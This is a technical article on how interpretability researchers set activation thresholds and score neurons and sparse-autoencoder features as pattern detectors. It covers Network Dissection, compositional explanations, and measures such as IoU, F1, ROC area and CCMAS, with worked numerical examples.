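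The share of inputs counted as firings also limits the scores a unit can achieve. If the share is smaller than the pattern's base rate, the unit can't fire often enough to find every case. With 60 firings and 1,241 Monarchs, recall can be at most 4.8%. Unit fc6.1199 achieves almost exactly that, so its low recall at this threshold is not evidence against it being a Monarch detector. If the share is larger than the base rate, some firings must be false alarms. When the top 0.5% of inputs count as firings and the base rate is 0.17%, precision can be at most 34%.

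When the share of inputs on which the unit fires equals the base rate, the number of firings equals the number of pattern cases, so precision and recall are equal. In the normal example this happens at a threshold of about 3.1, where both are 46%.

Using a fixed share of activations also sets a threshold for units that detect nothing. The top 0.5% of such a unit's activations may be barely stronger than its average, but they still count as firings.

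Physiologists usually set the threshold from a neuron's resting activity. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted a response when activity exceeded the resting average by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. Of the 993 neurons and small clusters of neurons they recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture. If resting activity followed a normal distribution, a measurement would exceed five standard deviations by chance about once in 3.5 million times.

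However, the spike counts of neurons that rarely fire do not follow a normal distribution. A neuron that fires at random, on average once every 50 seconds, has a mean of 0.014 spikes in the 0.7-second window that Quian Quiroga and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The threshold is therefore about 0.6 spikes, and a single stray spike exceeds it. The two-spike minimum prevents that spike from counting as a response.

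Later studies add more conditions. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016) also requires the response to differ significantly from the baseline in a paired t-test. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, the firing rate must stay above a threshold for at least 75 milliseconds, apart from very short dips. The threshold is four standard deviations above the baseline or 5 spikes per second, whichever is higher. The response must then pass a five-standard-deviation test on the number of spikes and a sign test across trials.

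A threshold given in standard deviations is hard to interpret without knowing what the standard deviation measures. *Local field potential sharp waves with diversified impact on cortical neuronal encoding* (2024), a study of responses to touch, uses a threshold of only two standard deviations. These measure variation between 2-millisecond bins, while the response is an average over 30 milliseconds. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so this threshold is stricter than two standard deviations of the 30-millisecond averages would be.

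An artificial network has no resting activity, so researchers who borrow the rule have to use the average over a dataset, which may contain the pattern. The threshold can then be too high for even a perfect detector to reach. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. If 5% of inputs contain the pattern, the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the five-standard-deviation threshold is 1.14, which the unit never reaches. The rule fails for this unit whenever more than 1 in 26 inputs contain the pattern. Computing the average and standard deviation only on inputs without the pattern avoids the problem, but requires labels.

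The plain average can work well when the pattern is present in about half of the inputs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, used it to look for neurons in RoBERTa whose activations predict the answer to a task, such as whether a film review is positive. They put 127 trainable vectors in front of each text and trained only these vectors until the model performed the task. They then recorded each neuron's activation on these vectors.

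Wang and colleagues set each neuron's threshold at its average activation over the training examples. They treated any activation above it as a prediction of "positive" and measured accuracy on separate examples. On two sets of film reviews, the best neuron reached 91.6% and 92.0%, about as good as the whole model with its trained vectors (91.8% and 91.6%). They called the best neurons "skill neurons". Adding random noise to these neurons reduced the model's accuracy much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons, so ranking neurons by accuracy seems to find ones that matter for the task.

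If half of the inputs contain the pattern, the overall average activation lies midway between the averages with and without it. This midpoint is the best threshold when both classes have normal distributions with equal variance and the two kinds of error are equally serious. When the pattern is rare, the overall average is close to the average without the pattern. In the Monarch example it is about 0.005, and a unit with that threshold would fire on half of all photographs, with a precision of 0.3%.

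Wang and colleagues also count neurons whose below-average activation predicts the answer. A neuron that is right 10% of the time scores 90%, because reversing its predictions would make it right 90% of the time. This scoring makes sense for finding information about a task, but a neuron with low activations on positive reviews is not a detector of positive reviews, though it may be a detector of negative ones.

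### Superposition and the threshold of zero

Many networks pass their activations through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit at zero sends nothing to the rest of the network, so counting any activation above zero as firing is a natural choice if the unit stays at or below zero whenever its pattern is absent. But in a layer with superposition, other features can easily push the unit above zero when the pattern is absent.

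Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions stores 16,384 features, each as a random direction of length 1. On a given input, 20 of them are active, each with a strength of 1. A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the layer's activations. An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading, and each of the other active features contributes a random amount with mean zero and variance 1/768. These variances add, so the interference from the 20 active features on an inactive one has a standard deviation of √(20/768), or about 0.16.

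This is small compared with 1, but 16,364 inactive features are exposed to it:

| Threshold | False firings per input | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 8,200 | almost none |
| 0.5 | about 16 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | about 0.1 | 3% |

At a threshold of zero, half of the inactive features fire, and fewer than 1 in 400 firings is real. At 0.5, false firings are still almost as common as real ones. At 0.7, false firings nearly disappear, and the layer misses fewer than one of its 20 active features on average. The cost rule gives a similar threshold, about 0.67, if it uses each feature's base rate of 20/16,384 (0.12%) and weights false firings and misses equally.

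The calculation assumes that the directions are random and independent, that all active features are equally strong, and that their total interference is roughly normal. In real networks, related features may have similar directions and tend to be active together, so interference between them can be much larger. A trained autoencoder can also learn to subtract some of the interference, and so do better than this simple reading.

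The best threshold also depends on how many features are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active per input. These features vary in strength and are related to one another, but if all 34 had a strength of 1 and random directions, the interference would have a standard deviation of 0.21. A threshold of 0.7 would then produce about seven false firings per input and miss 8% of the active features. A threshold that works for inputs with few active features may therefore be too low for inputs with many.

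Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know which features are truly active, so they can calculate the precision and recall of every sparse feature. They count any activation above zero as firing. This excludes weak activations in several of the autoencoders they tested, because those autoencoders set weak activations to zero. They found a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on how many features fire on average, and none of the autoencoders was perfect.

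### Thresholds inside sparse autoencoders

An ordinary ReLU autoencoder can suppress false firings only by subtracting a constant from a feature before applying the ReLU. In the interference example, subtracting 0.5 would bring most of the noise below zero, but would also reduce a true activation of 1 to 0.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) solves this with JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

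The autoencoder learns these thresholds during training. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty, λ, for every feature that fires. Raising a threshold slightly sets a few activations just above it to zero, which removes the penalty for each of them but usually increases the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the threshold until zeroing an activation at the threshold increases the error by λ on average. In the simplest case, where the feature's direction has length 1 and the other features account for everything else in the input, zeroing an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error. The threshold then settles at √λ, so a penalty of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5.

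On any set of inputs, usually no activation lies exactly at the threshold, so a tiny change in the threshold changes nothing and the usual training method gets no signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the effect of changing the threshold from the inputs whose activations fall within a narrow window around it.

This procedure uses no pattern labels. A learned threshold is the point where a feature improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty, and the best threshold for detecting lamps may be higher or lower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results suggest that some learned thresholds are poor for detection. Features that fired on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up fewer than 0.06% of the features, or about 80 in a dictionary of 131,072. When five people rated randomly chosen features, those from JumpReLU autoencoders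 were about as interpretable as those from two other designs.

Learned thresholds also depend on training conditions. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training with the two highest levels of added noise produced averages of 122 and 203 active JumpReLU features per input, against a target of 256. The noise pushed activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

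For each input, TopK autoencoders keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes this as a threshold equal to the kth largest activation for that input. The threshold therefore changes from input to input, and whether a feature fires depends partly on the other features' activations. Suppose k is 3 and a lamp feature has an activation of 2. It fires if the other features have activations of 5, 1 and 0.5, but not if they have activations of 5, 4 and 3.

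A researcher who tests this feature as a lamp detector will find that it misses more lamps in cluttered rooms, where many other features are strongly active. In a nearly empty picture, it can be active when there is no lamp, because the autoencoder still keeps three features, however weak they are. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that using exactly k features for every token is probably not ideal, and would prefer to fix only the average number.

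Still, removing weak activations appears to help. Gao and colleagues automatically described features with short sequences of tokens, some containing wildcards, and checked how well each description matched the feature's firing. TopK features had more than 1.5 times the precision and over 0.9 times the recall of ReLU features from autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity. (Gao and colleagues swap the two terms because they score the description, not the feature.) These descriptions can capture only very simple patterns, so the comparison may not hold for more abstract features.

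*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets some inputs use more features than others. During training, the autoencoder keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, rather than a fixed number for each input. Whether a feature fires then depends on the other inputs in the batch, so after training the autoencoder switches to a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest positive activation kept in a batch, averaged over several batches. All features share it, whereas JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature.

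Researchers can also replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training, so that whether a feature fires depends only on its own activation. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold reconstructs the layer as well as TopK does if it is high enough to leave fewer than k features active on average. With a lower threshold, the reconstruction is worse than with TopK at the same average number of active features. Training with two values of k at once almost removed this difference.

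### Which rule suits which purpose

Researchers who use labels to choose a threshold should count hits and false alarms on different data from the data they used to choose it. All researchers should publish the threshold with their results.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the label whenever the unit fires | Set precision, such as 95% | Recall may be very low |
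| Using the unit as a classifier with known costs | Likelihood-ratio rule, or best accuracy if the costs are equal | Needs the base rate of the data it will be used on |
| Comparing patterns with different base rates | Best informedness | Many false alarms for rare patterns |
| Comparing thousands of units without labels | Fixed top share | Limits precision or recall |
| Separating two equally common classes | Average activation | Fails for rare patterns |
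| Checking whether a neuron responds to a stimulus at all | Resting average plus several standard deviations | Needs a baseline without the pattern and a minimum response |
| Studying a sparse feature as the autoencoder uses it | Above zero, after JumpReLU or TopK | Ignores pattern labels; with TopK, firing depends on other features |

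## Network Dissection step by step

The people who named the lamp channel in 2015 looked only at its 60 strongest images, so nobody knew how many lamps it missed. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human judges with a dataset in which every pixel already has labels. This made it possible to compare every unit in a layer with more than a thousand patterns and count misses as well as hits.

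### From activations to a label

The dataset is called Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled", and merges five earlier image collections. In slides for a talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues count 63,305 images and 1,197 patterns, ranging from colours and textures to objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Object and part labels follow outlines in the image, while a texture or scene label covers the whole image.

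For each unit, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation per cell.
2. Find the activation that only 0.5% of all cells in the dataset exceed. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask. Each pixel gets an average of the nearest cells, weighted by closeness, so a pixel halfway between a cell at 8 and a cell at 4 gets 6.
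4. Count every pixel that reaches the threshold as a firing.
5. For each pattern, divide the number of pixels with both firing and pattern by the number with either. This is the intersection over union, or IoU, and the counts cover all scored images together.
6. Label the unit with the pattern that has the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

If a unit fires on 500,000 pixels, lamps cover 300,000, and the two overlap on 100,000, their union is 700,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.14. That is well above the cutoff, although precision is only 20% and recall 33%.

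The coarse grid lowers even a good detector's score. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell therefore corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a thin lamp stand.

Bau and colleagues don't derive the 0.04 cutoff. They report that other cutoffs change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This stability supports comparisons between networks but does little to support the label on any one unit.

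### Detectors by layer, network and task

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from the automatic procedure. The test covered only units for which workers had already confirmed a human description. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, also give the kinds of pattern in each layer of the scene-trained AlexNet:

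| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Colour or texture | Object | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, and object detectors dominate the later ones. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, but even there the workers rejected 29% of them when judging them against the images that activate each unit most. One reason is that the procedure can only choose words that Broden contains. For example, people called one unit in the fourth layer a "windows" detector, but the procedure matched it with the texture "chequered".

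To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct patterns that the units match, so six lamp detectors count as one. According to the talk slides, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene were object detectors, covering 40 different objects. ResNet had the most distinct patterns, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more distinct patterns than training on objects.

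Layer size accounts for some of this ranking. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and VGG's has 512, and VGG has the highest number of distinct patterns per unit. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units also increased the number of distinct patterns, with almost no change in accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add a significant number of new patterns.

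The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. In self-supervised training, a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by putting the pieces of a cut-up photograph back in order. Networks trained this way had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

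The best units score far above 0.04. On the project page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show a ResNet unit for trains with an IoU of 0.293 and one for dogs with 0.216. VGG's best unit for houses reaches only 0.070. A score in this range doesn't guarantee that the label covers everything the unit responds to. GoogLeNet's unit 759 has an IoU of 0.144 for airplanes, but Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

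### Random mixtures of units

A layer might represent airplanes without any single unit detecting them. Bau and colleagues tested whether this matters, using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They replaced its 256 units with 256 mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original units. The weights formed a random rotation, which preserves all distances and angles. The mixtures therefore contain exactly the same information as the original units, and the next layer could recover the original activations by reversing the rotation.

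The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct patterns than the original units. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer only part of the way, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

The rotated layer was almost as useful to the network as the original. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes and retrained the layers above, once with the original units as input and once with mixtures of those units. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the mixtures.

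Training therefore aligns patterns with individual units much more often than chance would, and a unit's label describes more than an arbitrary direction in the layer. But the number of detectors doesn't measure how much a layer represents, because a rotation can remove most detectors without removing any information. The experiment compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether other directions, such as those of sparse features, match patterns better.

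Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for BERT seems to point the other way, since their annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. But those annotators saw only the top ten sentences. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, although its IoU for heads over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit. (BERT is also a different kind of network, and its neurons may really be less special.)

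Some training methods may unintentionally rotate a layer. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of distinct patterns. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### What the threshold and the cutoff exclude together

The 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cutoff look like separate choices, but together they rule out some patterns for every possible unit. Suppose a unit fires on a share q of the scored pixels and a pattern covers a share p. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the combined area can't be smaller than the larger one. So

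IoU ≤ (smaller of p and q) / (larger of p and q)

With q = 0.5%, a unit's IoU with a pattern that covers 12.5% of the scored pixels is at most 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. For a pattern that covers 0.02%, the maximum is 0.02/0.5, which is also 0.04. So no unit can pass the 0.04 cutoff for a pattern that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the scored pixels.

Between these limits, the cutoff requires very different things of different patterns:

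| Share of pixels with the pattern | Highest possible IoU | IoU if firing is unrelated | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Recall at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 100% | 4% |

If firing and pattern are independent, they overlap on a share pq of the pixels, and the IoU is pq/(p + q − pq). At p = 5% this is about 0.005, and at this threshold it never exceeds 0.005 for any pattern. The cutoff is therefore at least eight times what an unrelated unit would score on average. (The highest of more than a thousand scores will be above average by luck.)

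For a pattern that covers 0.5% of the pixels, however, a unit passes with a precision and recall of 8% each. Gale and colleagues' middle standard requires both to be above 50%, which implies an IoU above 1/3. None of the units on the project page reaches that IoU, though they might meet the standard at another threshold, or if precision and recall were calculated over whole images instead of pixels.

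The limits of 12.5% and 0.02% need a qualification. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the whole dataset, but they score a pattern only on images that have at least one label of the same category. They score a texture, for instance, only on images with a texture label, because the other images may contain textures that nobody labelled. A unit may fire on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in those images. In general, the limits are 25 times and one twenty-fifth of the share on which it actually fires. If a unit fires on 2% of the scored pixels, patterns that cover anything from 0.08% to 50% can pass. (The share also shifts slightly because the threshold comes from the coarse map, before enlargement.)

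The restriction can also hide false alarms. A unit fires on 0.5% of Broden's pixels, which would fill about 317 images if all images were the same size. An average texture fills 140. Suppose a unit fires on every pixel of those 140 images, on no other texture image, and otherwise only on kitchens and streets. Its IoU for the texture is 1 because the kitchens and streets are excluded, but it would be 0.44 over the whole dataset.

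This may help explain why the online workers accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 96% of the human labels.

The limits hold almost exactly for colours, because every pixel has one of 11 colour labels and so no image is excluded from the calculation. An average colour covers 9% of the pixels, which allows an IoU of at most 0.055. Even an ideal detector for such a colour would barely pass, and one for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels would fail. The scoring may therefore be part of the reason why few colour detectors are found in a network.

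### What changed in 2020

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed the threshold and the labels. They set each threshold so that the unit fires on the top 1% of positions. The labels come from a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which pattern, so researchers can score 1,825 patterns on any image. They computed IoU over all images in a held-out set, no longer restricting them by category, and kept the cutoff at 0.04.

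If the share of firings doubles and the cutoff stays the same, the limits become 25% and 0.04%. The precision needed to pass falls from 42% to 23% for a pattern that covers 5% of the pixels, while the recall needed rises from 23% to 42% for one that covers 0.1%. Counts from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) and slightly more parts (25). Some of these parts may be halves of objects, because Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object to the list of parts.

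The labels are now uncertain because they come from a segmentation model, whose average IoU is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. A unit's score therefore measures its agreement with another imperfect network. Random labelling errors would usually lower the score, but the score rises if an airplane unit also responds to things the model mislabels as airplanes.

Bau and colleagues checked one unit on separate images with human labels. Unit 150 had an IoU of 9.0% for airplanes, although the network had learned only scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". They then used the unit's highest activation in each image to separate two airplane classes from the other 998 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The balanced accuracy (the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate) was 85.6%, so a unit with a low IoU can still distinguish whole images quite well.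 However, if both error rates were 14.4% and all classes were equally common, only about 1% of the images it flagged would show airplanes.

### Logical combinations of patterns

Network Dissection gives each unit only one label, even if the unit responds to several patterns. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) also allows formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labeled water or river, except the blue ones. Its IoU with the unit's firings is calculated the same way as for a single label.

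They tested this on the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet, again setting the threshold so that 0.5% of the activations exceeded it. Unit 106 has an IoU of 0.05 with its best single pattern, "bullring", 0.12 with a formula of up to three patterns, and 0.17 with up to ten. The longest formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but excludes football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a poor label.

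Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their ten-pattern formulas. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and 31% to at least some unrelated patterns. Sometimes a formula lists seemingly unrelated objects because Broden has no word for what they share. The objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, all have vertical rails.

Across the layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single patterns to 0.099 with up to ten. An increase was to be expected, because the longer limit still allows every shorter formula, so the best score cannot fall. A longer formula can also add patterns with OR until it covers about as many pixels as the unit fires on.

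Adding a pattern with OR easily raises a low score. The new pattern's pixels add to the overlap where the unit fires and to the combined area where it doesn't, so an IoU of 0.05 increases whenever the unit fires on more than about 5% of the newly covered pixels. By chance it would fire on about 0.5%, but with over 1,000 patterns to try, some of them in only a few images, a few will probably exceed 5% by luck. Scoring the finished formula on images not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real. For the same reason, the 0.04 cutoff is much easier to pass with ten patterns than with one.

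Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted any activation above zero as firing. One neuron had an IoU of 0.465 with a formula that is mainly about the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Another had an IoU of 0.586, but its formula required little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Many sentence pairs fit that description, and Mu and Andreas marked the neuron as "unclear". A formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires often can get a high score with a formula that fits almost any input.

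### Complete searches and labels without annotators

Broden's patterns and three ways to join them give about 15 billion formulas of up to three patterns. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. The search can miss the best formula if that formula starts with a pattern that scores badly alone.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to search all the formulas. For each unfinished formula, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU of its extensions, and discards the formula if another is already certain to do better. On Broden the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

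Beam search had returned a formula different from the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For these units, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Beam search therefore finds nearly the best score, but the wording of its formulas is less reliable.

Different descriptions can have the same score. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not imply it.

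La Rosa and Gilpin also point out that if formulas could be any length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. A better search can't solve this problem, which is one reason to keep formulas short. They limit theirs to three patterns.

Labels are the other bottleneck, since people have to outline every pattern in every image. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also from 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin replace the outlines with a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects vertical rails can add "vertical rails" to the list and run the search again. La Rosa and Gilpin also use several ranges of activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduced this method because earlier formulas described only the highest activations.

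For the highest range in a scene-trained ResNet, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. The model may have labelled things that people overlooked, or it may make some of the same mistakes as the units. For a new word such as "vertical rails", researchers would need to check at least a sample of the model's outlines by hand before trusting the score.

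## Scoring how well a unit detects a pattern

Network Dissection scores units by IoU, but researchers use many other scores, and these can differ widely for the same unit. For unit fc6.1199, the Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet, they range from 0.05 to 0.98. Most of the difference arises because some formulas don't count misses and others don't account for how rare the pattern is.

### Scores at one threshold

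Once a researcher has chosen an activation threshold, a score depends only on the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The cheapest score is precision among the top activations:

precision at k = (inputs with the pattern among the k highest activations) / k

Zhou and colleagues used k = 60. Only those k inputs need labels, which saves a lot of work. But the formula leaves out the other inputs, so the score doesn't depend on how many lamps the unit misses.

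The F1 score, which Gurnee and colleagues used for their probes, combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (firings + pattern cases)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Suppose 59 of a unit's 60 firings are correct, but the dataset contains 1,241 cases of the pattern. The ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.52, while F1 is 0.09.

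F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Network Dissection's IoU cutoff of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08.

### Scores that need no threshold

The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a random input with the pattern activates the unit more than a random input without it, counting a tie as half. The area does not depend on how many inputs each group contains, so it can be close to 1 while precision is very low.

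A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under it is the average precision, where each step counts in proportion to the recall it adds:

area = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall) × (precision at that threshold)

A perfect detector scores 1 on both the area under the precision-recall curve and the area under the ROC curve. A unit whose activations are unrelated to the pattern scores 0.5 on the ROC area but only the pattern's base rate on the precision-recall area.

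The two areas differ most for rare patterns. The invented unit in the earlier Monarch example, with average activations of 3 on Monarchs and 0 elsewhere, has an ROC area of 0.98, but its precision-recall area is only about 0.45 because Monarchs are so rare.

Correlation compares the activations with a label that is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent:

correlation = (mean with the pattern − mean without it) / (standard deviation of all activations) × √(base rate × (1 − base rate))

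The correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of a pattern reaches 1 only if the unit has one fixed activation with the pattern and a lower fixed activation without it, so random variation on inputs without the pattern lowers the score. The unit in the Monarch example has a correlation of only 0.12. Replacing every activation above 3.1 with 1 and all others with 0 raises the correlation to 0.45. A low correlation can therefore mean that the unit has a lot of background activity, even if the label is right.

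For a unit that is either on or off, the correlation with a rare pattern is roughly the square root of precision × recall.

The lamp unit from the first section shows how the scores respond to the base rate. Here its activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same:

| Score | Lamps in 5% of images | Lamps in 0.5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 16% |
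| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| ROC area | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |

In the right-hand column, five out of six firings are wrong. The ROC area is unchanged, and accuracy is slightly higher.

### Scores from average activations

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares a unit's average activation on one class with its average on everything else:

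CCMAS = (mean for the class − mean for other classes) / (mean for the class + mean for other classes)

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the class selectivity index from indices that neuroscientists use. The index compares a unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most with its mean activation for all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) used the index partly because it is easy to compute and differentiable, so it can be part of the training loss.

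Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 10% of the images in a class and on 0.05% of all other images, and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for the class and 0.005 for the other images, so its CCMAS is 0.995/1.005, or about 0.99. But its recall is only 10%. If the class makes up 1,000 of a million images, the unit has 100 hits and about 500 false alarms, so its precision is about 17%.

The reason is that, for any unit that is either off or on at a fixed strength, CCMAS simplifies to

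(recall − false-positive rate) / (recall + false-positive rate)

This score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is 200 in the example. A unit that fires on every image in the class and on 0.5% of the others has the same ratio, so it also scores 0.99, even though its recall is ten times as high.

Gale and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, a unit that responds to a single image and has a CCMAS of 1. In their opposite case, a unit is strongly active on everything but slightly more active on one class. All its top images come from that class, yet its CCMAS is 0.06 because the background activity makes the denominator large.

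A unit with a high CCMAS for one class can also score almost as high for another. In AlexNet's seventh layer, the average unit scored 0.848 for its best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the class with the highest precision among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged a different weakness, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and found similar results.

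Researchers still select units by average activations. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* divides the difference between two groups' means by the groups' average spread. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) requires a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each other category, with a t-statistic above 7. With 288 images per category, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations is enough to reach that threshold, even though the corresponding p-value is about 7 in a trillion. If the activations are normally distributed, the ROC area for such a difference is only 0.66.

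### The AlexNet comparison

Gale and colleagues compared the scores on real units. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers. For each unit and measure, they used whichever of the 1,000 classes gave the best score. Leaving out misclassified photographs probably made the units look more selective, because it removed difficult cases.

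Many units scored much higher on CCMAS than on precision. In the seventh layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 in their top 60 photographs. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of 11% in its top 100. The unit with the highest CCMAS in the sixth layer had a precision of 1%.

Across all the units, CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38 with precision, 0.14 with informedness, and 0.09 with recall at 95% precision. Ranking the units by CCMAS would therefore give mostly different top candidates from ranking them by recall.

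Unit fc6.1199 looks like an excellent Monarch detector on two of the measures, with a precision of 98% in its top 60 photographs and a CCMAS of 0.92. Its average activation on Monarchs is 39, so the CCMAS implies an average of about 1.6 on everything else. But its activations on Monarchs cover the whole range from 0 to its maximum of 95, which is better evidence against it being a Monarch detector than its 5% recall at the top-60 threshold.

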